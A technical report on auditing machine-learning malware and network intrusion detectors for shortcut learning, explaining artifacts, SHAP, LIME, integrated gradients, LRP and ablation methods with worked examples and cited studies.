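# Auditing malware and intrusion detectors for shortcuts with feature attribution and ablation

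## What a shortcut is and what an audit has to show

A malware detector classifies files or apps as harmful or harmless, and a network intrusion detector does the same for traffic. To build many of these detectors, engineers now collect and label examples of each class, then train a machine learning model to predict the labels. Such a model can score well for the wrong reason. If every attack in the collection came from one laptop, that laptop's address predicts attacks very well within the collection but doesn't help detect attacks from other machines. Auditors look for this kind of error with feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to the model's output, and ablation, which removes features and measures how the results change.

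### How engineers train and score a detector

Researchers usually split the labelled collection at random, often 80% for training and 20% for testing, and report how the trained model does on the test part. Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R). Plain accuracy misleads when one class dominates. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, audited a collection of 3.6 million records of traffic among internet-connected devices. Because 79.49% of the traffic is benign, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about four times in five. They instead report Macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 for benign traffic and the F1 for attacks.

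Network detectors often work from flow records, each a row of summary statistics about one network connection. Each row in Roy and Minu's collection has 98 attributes. They discarded 17 as administrative notes or traces of the labels. Of the 81 that remain, 55 describe behaviour, such as traffic volume, duration, packet sizes and the gaps between packets. Most of the rest is metadata that identifies who, where and when, including six host identifiers, two port numbers and six absolute timestamps.

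For apps and programs, a script typically extracts a long list of features from the file, such as the permissions an Android app requests or the web addresses in its code, and the model takes that list as input. Some neural networks instead take the raw bytes of a packet or an executable file. Engineers then don't have to choose features, but the model can still learn shortcuts. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, examined two byte-level malware detectors and found that they relied heavily on the empty space a compiler leaves in a file, at the expense of the compiled code. Their dataset was small, so the finding is a reason to check other byte-level detectors for this shortcut, but not a reliable estimate of how much they depend on it.

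### Artifacts and shortcuts

An artifact is a property of the data that separates the classes only because of how someone collected or prepared the data. A shortcut is a particular trained model's reliance on an artifact instead of the behaviour its builders want it to detect. A dataset can therefore contain an artifact even if no model has learned a shortcut from it.

*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, makes the same distinction formally. It calls an attribute *a* an artifact for a label *y* when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y) in the training data, that is, when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. A trained model may rely on only some of these attributes. The inequality is too broad on its own because it also covers legitimate evidence, such as a very high packet rate, which should change the probability that a connection belongs to a flooding attack. Whether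 a correlation is an artifact depends on where it came from, which the inequality does not take into account.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, take a similar position on network traffic. They rank packet fields by mutual information with the label (how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label) and treat a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for a shortcut. However, a shortcut can exist without a high-ranking field, because some fields predict the label only in combination. For example, attacks might always use port 80 from machine A and port 443 from machine B, while benign traffic uses the opposite pairings and all four combinations are equally common. Neither the machine nor the port alone gives any information about the label, but together they separate the classes perfectly.

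Artifacts mostly enter when the data come from unrepresentative or mismatched sources. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) calls this sampling bias and cites an Android collection where the web address of an app store helped to mark apps as benign. The paper's appendix adds confounding, where an outside factor happens to vary with the label. Arp and colleagues also point out that a correlation can be spurious for one purpose and valid for another. An attacker's address is worth blocking on the network where that attacker is active this week, but it is an artifact for a product meant to recognise the same attack anywhere. An auditor therefore has to know the detector's purpose before calling anything an artifact.

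A test set drawn at random from the same collection as the training data cannot reveal a shortcut. A rule that responds to an attack's behaviour and a rule that checks only the source address can score differently only on records where they disagree, and a random split leaves those records as rare in the test set as in the training set. In six of the seven attack categories that Roy and Minu examined, 677,429 of 680,865 attack flows (99.5%) came from a single machine. A rule that flagged everything from that machine would therefore find about 99.5% of those attacks in any random test sample, and none of them once the attacker moved to another computer. Collecting more data in the same way would not help, since the proportion would stay the same.

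Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate shortcuts with a toy dataset of stars and moons. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, moons appeared in the other two corners, and the moons were smaller. A network could therefore classify matching test data by shape, location or the number of white pixels. The network they trained used location, which became apparent only when they moved the shapes. They define a shortcut by its outcome, as a rule that succeeds on test data from the same distribution but fails on systematically different data, so identifying one requires a second dataset. This report defines a shortcut by its cause, so identifying one requires knowing how the original dataset was made. The two definitions will usually pick out the same cases.

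*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method that deliberately trains several models to score similarly on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. This confirms that a model's score on familiar data does not show which rule it has learned. The paper also warns that a good score on unfamiliar data can be an accident, so a detector that passes one test on such data may still be using a shortcut that happens to work there too.

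### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who reports that a detector's high score rests on a shortcut is asserting three things at once:

1. *Use.* The trained model's output depends on the feature. Feature attribution bears on this, with methods such as SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. So does masking, which replaces the feature's value at test time and leaves the trained model unchanged.
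2. *Artifact.* The feature's link to the label comes from how people collected or prepared the data. The evidence is knowledge of that process. An attribution score cannot supply it, because a model can rely just as heavily on a legitimate signal.
3. *Dependence.* The reported performance needs the feature. Retraining ablation bears on this: train the model again without the feature or group of features, and compare.

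A detector has a shortcut if it uses an artifact. Whether its performance depends on that artifact is a separate question, as Roy and Minu's timestamps show. The makers of the dataset recorded benign traffic first and then each type of attack in a separate, non-overlapping window, so the timestamps are an artifact. LightGBM, a common program for building ensembles of decision trees, reached a Macro-F1 of 92.58% on the behavioural features alone and 99.28% when it also had the timestamps. This suggests that its performance depended on them, although the lower figure had a standard deviation of about eight points over only three random splits. A linear classifier scored 90.62% both with and without the timestamps. Its weights on them were not zero (0.26 on average in absolute size, against up to 5.92 for behavioural features), so it used the artifact, but with no measurable effect on its score.

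Removing the host identifiers lowered LightGBM's Macro-F1 only from 88.36% to 88.07%, even though one machine sent nearly all the attacks in six categories. The original model may still have used the identifiers, because the remaining port and protocol fields may have carried some of the same information.

Masking a feature at test time can overstate how much of a model's accuracy requires that feature. Arp and colleagues tested two systems that identify a programmer from source code. Many of the programmers pasted the same unused template into every file. When the researchers deleted unused code from the test files only, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original for the two systems. The original models relied heavily on the templates, but retrained models could reach most of the same accuracy without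 them.

### How common the problem is

Nobody has a good estimate of how many published detectors rely on shortcuts, largely because few people have checked. The best figure comes from the same work by Arp and colleagues. They chose 30 papers published between 2011 and 2020 at the four leading academic security conferences and checked each for ten methodological pitfalls. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, and a third joined the discussion to settle disagreements. Agreement before these discussions was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832 (values above 0.8 are conventionally considered reliable).

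The reviewers found spurious correlations, their term for a model's adaptation to artifacts, in six of the 30 papers (20%). One more paper had the problem in part and discussed it. The reviewers could not tell whether two others had it, a verdict they connect with papers that do not try to explain the model's decisions. They marked the problem as not present in the remaining 21.

The 20% is probably a lower bound. The reviewers worked from the papers and their accompanying code and data, gave authors the benefit of the doubt, and recorded a pitfall as absent where authors had corrected it or narrowed their claims. They also found sampling bias, a common source of artifacts, at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Some of the gap between those two figures is likely due to shortcuts that no one looked for. The 30 papers were not a random sample, and only ten of them concern malware or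 network intrusion, so the 20% does not carry over directly to either field. Lack of awareness seems to be part of the problem, since the papers discussed only 22% of the instances across all ten pitfalls.

Security researchers mostly use explanation methods for purposes other than finding shortcuts. In *SoK* (short for systematization of knowledge), Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on explainable machine learning in security and classified 75 studies from them. In 58%, the explanations help a model user, such as an analyst deciding whether an alert deserves attention. Only 22.3% support model designers, who build the detector and need to verify that it works as intended. That 22.3% includes research on whether the explanations themselves are reliable, so an even smaller share is devoted to finding faulty features.

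### What an auditor needs before starting

The auditor needs the model, the training data, a record of how the data were collected, and a suitable test split. Missing any of these limits the claims the auditor can support. Masking, SHAP and LIME can work with only the finished model's inputs and outputs, but integrated gradients also requires access to the network's internals. Retraining ablation requires the training data and settings. An outsider who has only a finished commercial detector can therefore gather evidence that it uses a feature, but will struggle to show more than that.

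The collection record should list the machine and time of each traffic capture, the store or archive each file came from, the labelling procedure and any later processing. Auditors can sometimes rebuild parts of this record from the data. Roy and Minu, for example, found the single attacking machine and the separate recording windows by tabulating source addresses and start times. This works only if the publisher kept those columns, which is a reason to ask for them even when the detector never uses them as input.

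Each capture session or collection source should go entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. Roy and Minu compared a random split with one that kept each of 126 capture files whole in this way. With host identifiers removed, LightGBM's attack recall was 79.65% on the separated captures and 93.65% on the random split. False alarms were also higher on the random split, and Macro-F1 hardly differed (88.07% against 88.00%), so an auditor who compared only Macro-F1 would have missed the effect. For Android apps, Arp and colleagues built a separate dataset for each of three markets so that a classifier couldn't benefit from telling the markets apart.

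Separating captures between training and test data does not always expose a shortcut. With timestamps among the features, LightGBM scored 99.28% on the separated captures and 99.57% on the random split. All the captures of one attack type fall within the same recording window, so the training data still includes that window when some captures are held out for testing. A split can expose an artifact only if the artifact differs between the training and test data. For these timestamps, that would require a second recording of the same attacks at another time, which the dataset does not include.

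## Computing feature attributions for a detector

Feature attribution methods explain one decision at a time, so auditors compute scores for many files or connections and combine them into a ranking of features. Most methods compare the detector's output on the real input with its output when some features are missing. They differ in what value they substitute for a missing feature and in how they divide credit among features that act together.

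A detector with two features is enough to show both differences. Let a = 1 if a connection uses a port typical of the attacks in the training data, and b = 1 if its packet count is high. The detector's attack score is

f(a, b) = 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.2b + 0.1ab.

The score is 0.1 with neither property, 0.7 with the port alone, 0.3 with the high count alone and 1.0 with both. Together the two properties raise the score by 0.1 more than the sum of their separate effects, so each method needs a rule for dividing that 0.1 between them.

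### SHAP

SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it jointly. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this rule to model outputs. The calculation starts with every feature missing, adds the features one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's SHAP value is its average change over all possible orders.

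For a connection with a = b = 1 and a reference of a = b = 0, the two features can be added in either order. Adding the port first raises the score by 0.6, and the count then adds 0.3. Adding the count first raises it by 0.2, and the port then adds 0.7. The port's average contribution is 0.65 and the count's is 0.25, which sum to the 0.9 rise in the score.

For M features, the score of feature i is

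φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and v(S) is the output when the detector has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only these scores satisfy three conditions together. The scores and the base value, which is the output with every feature missing, add up to the model's output. A missing feature scores zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's score does not fall. However, the proof takes v as given, and the auditor has to choose it.

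Most detectors can't accept an input with missing values, so computing v(S) requires stand-ins. These usually come from background data, a set of reference records. The software copies the known values from the explained input into each background record, runs the detector on the combined records and averages the outputs. It can draw the stand-ins regardless of the known values or only from records that match them, and the two options give different results when features are correlated.

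For the same detector and connection, the choice of background can make the port either the dominant feature or a minor one. Against a single reference with the attack port and a low count (a = 1, b = 0), the port scores 0 and the count scores 0.3. Against a reference with only the high count, the port scores 0.7 and the count scores 0. If the background has ten records, nine with the port and a low count and one with neither, each feature's score is its average over the ten. The port then scores 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065, and the count scores 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.295.

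An auditor who suspects that a port is a shortcut should compute SHAP scores for attacks using benign traffic as the background. If the background consists mostly of attacks, nearly every record in it shares the suspect port, so the port gets little credit. Published SHAP scores are hard to interpret unless the paper states the background.

#### Kernel and tree estimators

Exact calculation by the formula is hopeless for most detectors. The 81 usable features in the traffic collection that Roy and Minu audited have 2⁸¹ subsets, about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of subsets instead and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. A subset of size s gets the weight

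(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, which forces the linear model to match the detector exactly at both ends. In the two-feature example, the scores must therefore sum to 0.9. The fit then gets as close as it can to 0.6 for the port alone and 0.2 for the count alone, which gives 0.65 and 0.25 again.

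Kernel SHAP works on any model that accepts queries, but it is slow. With 1,000 subsets and 100 background records, explaining one file takes 100,000 queries. The scores also vary from run to run because the subsets are a random sample.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that computes Shapley values exactly for ensembles of decision trees. The algorithm follows the input down each tree. At a split on a known feature, it takes the same branch as the input. At a split on a missing feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. Because it tracks all subsets of features at once, it needs on the order of TLD² steps for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D. For 1,000 trees with 31 leaves and depth 8, that is about two million steps.

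On a medical dataset with 333 features and 10,745 patient visits, sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to reduce the noise to an acceptable level, whereas the tree algorithm has no sampling noise.

This default version takes its stand-ins from the record counts stored in the trees, so the background is always the training data. A second version uses background records that the auditor supplies, and can also explain a non-linear transformation of the output, such as the model's error on a record. Boosted trees such as LightGBM normally add up log-odds, so their default scores are contributions to the log-odds and not to the probability of an attack.

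A linear detector needs neither estimator. If the stand-ins are chosen without regard to correlations between features, the SHAP score of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ), where wⱼ is its weight. A feature that hardly varies therefore gets small scores even if its weight is large.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple model to the detector's behaviour around one input. LIME has four steps:

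1. Make N altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of its features switched off.
2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, usually with π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model g with at most K features that minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies z. Its coefficients are the attributions.

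In the two-feature example, the possible copies have outputs 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If all four occur equally often and switching off a feature halves a copy's weight, the best linear fit has coefficients of 0.667 for the port and 0.267 for the count. These sum to 0.933, more than the 0.9 by which the output rose. With equal weights, LIME's coefficients match the SHAP scores, 0.65 and 0.25. As σ shrinks, they approach 0.7 and 0.3, the drops in output from switching off each feature alone in the original connection.

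So σ determines how much credit each feature gets for effects that features produce jointly. Lundberg and Lee made this point earlier in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), where LIME's usual weights and the Shapley weights gave clearly different credit for non-linear effects.

The auditor also chooses N, K and what "switched off" means. Switching off suits an Android permission, which an app either requests or doesn't. A connection's duration has no off state, so the auditor must pick a replacement, such as the mean or a value from another record. K limits the length of the explanation, so a shortcut that ranks just below the cut-off does not appear.

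Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers that used at most ten known features per document, and LIME recovered over 90% of those features on average. A detector whose features interact strongly is harder to explain, because there may be no linear model that fits it well even near one input. Auditors should report how closely the linear model matched the detector on the altered copies. They should also repeat the run, since *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME explanations are themselves uncertain.

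### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a neural network's output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes. It takes little computation but misses features whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a detector's score rises from 0 to 1 as a scaled packet count goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. The gradient is zero for a connection with a count of 2, even though the count alone caused the alarm.

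Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

In the example, the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so a and b both equal t on it. The gradient for the port is 0.6 + 0.1b = 0.6 + 0.1t, which averages 0.65. The gradient for the count is 0.2 + 0.1t, which averages 0.25. With a reference of (1, 0), the count's score is 0.3 and the port's score is 0 because its factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) is 0.

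These scores match SHAP's because both methods split the product term ab evenly, but the two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value along the path and so alone limits the output. Shapley values give each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues regard a preference for either answer as somewhat subjective. An auditor can therefore get different feature rankings from two sound methods when a detector needs two signals at once.

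In practice the software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value, though a highly non-linear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The auditor can check the result by adding up the scores, which should total f(x) − f(x′). If they don't, the sum needs more points.

#### Choosing a reference

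Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and gives a model output close to zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. For an app described by thousands of yes-or-no features, the obvious equivalent is all zeros, but every feature the app lacks then equals its reference value and gets an attribution of exactly zero. The attributions therefore cannot show whether a detector treats the absence of some feature as a sign of malware. An all-zero flow record does not describe a possible connection, so an average over several benign records is probably a better reference for flow data.

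Raw bytes are harder still. A byte's number is only a label, so it makes no sense to move gradually from byte 16 to byte 144. Byte-level networks therefore usually convert each byte value to a learned list of numbers, its embedding. The auditor runs the path between embeddings and adds up the scores across each byte's list. There are at least two candidates for the reference:

- *An all-zero embedding.* This corresponds to no real byte. Sundararajan and colleagues found that it works well for text, because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. Nobody should assume the same of bytes without checking.
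- *The embedding of the zero byte or of a padding symbol.* This is a valid input, but any byte that already has this value scores zero. If the empty space behind the shortcut that Perasso and colleagues found consists of zero bytes, a zero-byte reference would hide it.

Even with a valid reference, the points along the path correspond to no real file, so the network is evaluated on off-distribution inputs. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the choice of reference as an open research question, so an auditor of a byte-level detector should use several references and check whether the same regions of the file receive high attributions with each.

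### Relevance propagation and LEMNA

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced for images, works backwards through a neural network. It divides the output score among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer down to the input. Each neuron's share is called its relevance. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. A common variant adds a small constant ε to the magnitude of the summed contributions before dividing by them, which keeps the shares from becoming very large when the contributions nearly cancel. Apart from the effect of ε, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

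LRP needs only one backward pass, so it is faster than integrated gradients, but its scores depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks with identical outputs for every input and got different LRP scores from them. An auditor comparing two versions of a detector could mistake such a difference for a change in behaviour.

*LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a relative of LIME designed for security. Like LIME, it fits a simple model to altered copies of an input, but it uses a weighted mixture of several linear models so that it can follow a curved decision boundary. It also penalises differences between the coefficients of neighbouring features, since adjacent instructions in a program often matter together. Guo and colleagues reported that LEMNA matched a malware classifier and a network for finding where functions start in a program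 much better than existing methods did. A later comparison, which included a rebuilt version of their malware classifier, did not confirm this.

### From single cases to a ranking

An auditor cannot read thousands of explanations and so needs a summary. The most common one is the mean absolute attribution, which averages the absolute values of each feature's scores over all records. Using absolute values stops positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it also hides which class the feature favours.

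More seriously, mean absolute attribution combines how strongly a feature acts with how often it does. Suppose a source port raises the attack score by 0.9 for one rare attack that makes up one record in 1,000, and has no effect on the others. Its mean absolute attribution is 0.0009. A harmless feature that shifts every output by 0.01 ranks far above it, even though the detector may recognise the rare attack only by the port. Lundberg and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model of mortality risk, where some medical measurements had low average importance but very large effects for a few people. They recommend plotting every record's attribution instead of only the average.

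Another summary counts the records in which a feature ranks in the top ten. A few extreme scores have little effect on this count, but it treats a feature that dominates a decision the same as one that ranks tenth. It also misses the rare-attack port, which would enter the top ten in only 0.1% of records.

To find rare shortcuts, the auditor should rank features separately for each class, and ideally for each attack type. Within the rare attack, the port's mean is 0.9. Separate rankings work only if the auditor explains enough records of every type. A random sample of 1,000 records would contain about one example of the rare attack, so the auditor should draw a fixed number from each type.

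In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) studied a network that detects malicious PDF files. They ranked features for each class using the five features that integrated gradients scored highest in each file. Counts of JavaScript elements ranked high for malicious files, 88.0% of which contained JavaScript, compared with 6.0% of benign files. JavaScript is a reasonable signal, though an attacker could avoid or disguise it. The number of trailer sections also ranked high, but the researchers considered it an artifact with hardly any connection to security.

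One feature in Warnecke and colleagues' ranking, the average position of the page markers, was present in 100% of both classes, so as a yes-or-no feature it can't separate any two files in the collection. An all-zero reference would explain its high rank, since the feature differs from zero in every file. A reference drawn from benign files would have given it an attribution of zero. Comparing a ranking with each feature's frequency in both classes, as they did, is an easy way to catch such cases.

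Ranking columns individually can also understate an artifact that several columns share. Roy and Minu's traffic records have six absolute timestamps, each of which may rank low on its own. SHAP scores are additive, so the auditor can sum the six timestamps' scores within each record before taking absolute values, and then rank recording time as a single item.

Features should be ranked separately for false alarms and for missed attacks. Lundberg and colleagues go further and attribute the model's error, rather than its output, to the features. They trained a model on one year of hospital records, ran it on the next three, and deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The swap was not noticeable in the overall error, but the error attributed to one of the rooms jumped when the labels were swapped. Similarly, if a detector uses the port as a shortcut, the port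 feature might reduce error on the original test set and increase it on traffic from another network. An error ranking computed only on the original test set is a poor way to find shortcuts, because a successful shortcut causes few errors there.

Reading some individual cases is still worthwhile. Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with a procedure that favours records whose explanations together cover the most important features. They tried it on a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but 57.3% accurate on a new collection of web pages. The explanations showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". A version trained without many of the misleading words was 88.6% accurate on the original posts and 69.0% accurate on the web pages. People with no machine learning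 expertise usually picked the better classifier after seeing explanations for a handful of documents. The procedure can still miss a rare shortcut, because it measures importance across all records.

### Which method suits which detector

Warnecke and colleagues ran the main early comparison in security. They rebuilt four neural detectors: Drebin+, which finds Android malware from a list of app features; Mimicus+, the PDF detector; DAMD, which reads the raw bytecode of Android apps; and VulDeePecker, which looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. They judged six explanation methods by six criteria:

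- *Descriptive accuracy:* how fast the detector's score falls as the top-ranked features are deleted.
- *Sparsity:* how few features get substantial scores.
- *Completeness:* whether the method gives a usable explanation for every input.
- *Stability:* how far the top features agree between repeated runs.
- *Efficiency:* the time per explanation.
- *Robustness:* whether an attacker can manipulate the explanation.

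The table gives their averages over the four detectors. For descriptive accuracy lower is better, and for sparsity and stability higher is better.

| Method | Access needed | Descriptive accuracy | Sparsity | Stability | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Network internals | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | Network internals | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
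| Plain gradients | Network internals | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| LEMNA | Queries | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| Kernel SHAP | Queries | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

"Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security" compares six attribution methods and recommends integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), or LIME when an auditor can only query the detector. None of the six was robust to manipulation. Although LEMNA was designed for security, it had lower descriptive accuracy than LIME on all four detectors tested.

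The query-based methods also failed on completeness. Few features make an app look malicious, so randomly deleting features from a benign app nearly always leaves it benign. When all the altered copies get the same label, the method has nothing to fit. This affected more than 65% of the Drebin+ dataset. For one benign app, Kernel SHAP returned only zeros, while plain gradients highlighted the touchscreen, launcher and internet-permission features. Warnecke and colleagues concluded that the combination of these three features was an artifact. An auditor relying on Kernel SHAP would have missed it for that app.

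The stability and completeness results are convincing, but there are reasons for caution about descriptive accuracy. The test deletes features by setting them to zero or a neutral value, which creates inputs outside the training distribution. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that a score may fall under such a test just because the network has never seen a similar input. The test may also favour integrated gradients if their reference is also zero. LIME and LEMNA used only 500 altered copies of each input, which is very few for DAMD, where an app can have 520,000 features.

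The comparison also left out tree ensembles, so its poor result for SHAP applies to the kernel estimator on neural networks, not to the exact tree algorithm. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, studied tree ensembles that classify Windows programs. They argue that SHAP's guarantees hold only after the analyst has chosen which features count as separate players, what replaces a missing feature, the background data, and how a set of present features maps to a real input. Different choices give different scores for the same file, so even an exact computation doesn't give a unique explanation. Manthena, Shajarian and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis*, found that research on explainable malware detection concentrates on Android, so there is less evidence for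 other platforms.

Tree SHAP is the natural choice for a tree ensemble, ideally with a background dataset that the auditor picks. Integrated gradients don't work for tree ensembles because a tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

For a neural network on a table of features, integrated gradients are a good default, and LRP is a fast way to check the result. Query-based methods such as LIME and LEMNA are even less suitable for networks on bytes or instructions than for those on tables. On DAMD, the top features from two runs of LIME overlapped by only 4% on average, and LEMNA took about an hour on the largest app. For one malicious app, LRP marked 14 instructions, while LEMNA marked 2,048. The main difficulty with integrated gradients on bytes is choosing the reference input.

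An auditor who can only query the detector has weaker options. The usual starting point is LIME, with several runs and many more than 500 perturbed copies of the input. If the detector returns a score rather than only a label, its outputs for these copies are more likely to vary enough for a useful fit. Warnecke and colleagues also trained substitute detectors on the original detector's outputs and applied LRP to the substitutes. The substitutes' top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 70% for Drebin+ and 55% for Mimicus+. For Drebin+, the substitutes overlapped more with one another (about 85%) than with the original, so agreement between several substitutes does not confirm that the original uses the same features.

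A vendor with something to hide can also manipulate a query-only audit. LIME and Kernel SHAP query the detector with artificial inputs that look unlike real files. Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack in which the vendor recognises these inputs and passes them to a harmless second model, so the explanation never reflects the detector that customers use.

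## Removing features and measuring the loss

Ablation measures how much worse a detector performs without a feature. The measured loss can differ greatly depending on whether the auditor removes the feature from a trained model's test data or trains a new model without it. This makes ablation results harder to interpret than they look, even though they are in metrics engineers already use, such as accuracy or F1, and attribution scores are not.

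### Five ways to remove a feature

- *Masking*, either with a constant or by shuffling the column between test records, measures how much this particular model relies on the feature.
- *Retraining without one feature* measures what the feature adds to all the others. Statisticians call it leave-one-covariate-out.
- *Retraining without a group*, such as all addresses or all timestamps, measures what the whole group adds to the remaining features.
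- *Repeated removal* means dropping the top-ranked features, retraining, ranking again and dropping the new top features. It shows how much has to go before performance falls. Auditors have used it on a detector built on nPrint, a bit-by-bit encoding of packets.
- *The single-feature test* trains a model on one feature alone and measures how well that feature predicts the label by itself. It gives no information about what any existing detector uses.

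These procedures can give different results without any of them being wrong. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives two small examples. If one feature is a noisy copy of another that determines the label, the copy does well in a single-feature test, but retraining without it doesn't hurt performance. If two features predict the label only in combination, each fails the single-feature test, but removing either one and retraining severely degrades a model that was perfect with both.

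The single-feature test is useful for finding shortcuts, although *xplainfi* (2026), which describes software for these measurements, calls it rarely useful because simpler statistics also show how one feature relates to the label. If a feature that should be unrelated to attacks predicts them well, the auditor has probably found an artifact.

### Two copies of the same artifact

Suppose that half the records in a collection are attacks, and that the attacker's IP address and hardware (MAC) address give exactly the same information about the label. A detector can reach 99% accuracy with either address alone, but only 70% with all the other features together. Suppose the trained detector happens to use only the IP address.

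| Procedure | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99% | – |
| Shuffle the IP address | 50% | 49 |
| Shuffle the MAC address | 99% | 0 |
| Retrain without the IP address | 99% | 0 |
| Retrain without the MAC address | 99% | 0 |
| Retrain without both | 70% | 29 |
| Train on the IP address alone | 99% | – |

Dropping either address doesn't lower the score because the retrained model switches to the other one. An auditor who retrained without one column at a time would conclude that neither address matters. Dropping both lowers the score by 29 points, which is how much the two artifacts inflate it. An auditor who removed features repeatedly would also find this, if they continued after the first step showed no loss.

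Shuffling the IP address lowers accuracy by 49 points, to chance level, because this detector never learned to use any other feature. The drop fairly describes this detector, which would fail if the attacker changed address. But it overstates how much a detector trained on this dataset needs the addresses to reach 99%, since a model retrained without them could still reach 70%.

### Why masking can exaggerate

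The detector in the example ignores the MAC address. If it used both the IP and MAC addresses, shuffling the IP column would pair one machine's IP address with another machine's MAC address. No such pair occurred in training, so the detector's output would depend on how the training algorithm happened to treat inputs it had no data on.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that shuffling misleads mainly because it forces models to extrapolate to unrealistic combinations of features. For example, if a medical model includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men. They also simulated data in which ten features had known effects on an outcome. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling made random forests and neural networks appear to rely on them more than on three other features with the same effect. The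 two often ranked above a feature whose true effect was 20% larger. Linear models did not have this problem, because they extrapolate in a straight line.

Shuffling can make a feature look important even when it is unrelated to the label. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a linear model learned the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, where x₁ and x₂ were almost identical and neither was related to the outcome. The two parts nearly cancel on unshuffled data, but shuffling either column breaks the cancellation and raises the model's error.

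One way to avoid impossible records is to draw replacement values only from those that are plausible given the other features. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes methods of this kind. These methods don't help when one feature exactly duplicates the information in another. Given the MAC address, for example, the only plausible IP address is the original one, so the replacement changes nothing and the measured loss is zero.

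Hooker and Mentch found that retraining errs in the opposite direction, understating the importance of correlated features. The most reliable check they know of is to remove pairs of features together and retrain. With 81 features there are 3,240 pairs, so an auditor will usually need to use knowledge of the data to choose which groups to remove.

### ROAR

In deep learning, the distinction between masking and retraining owes much to ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, designed it to compare attribution methods. (The two papers' lead authors are different Hookers.) ROAR has four steps:

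1. Train a network and compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked share of pixels, say 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the attribution method is supposed to be.

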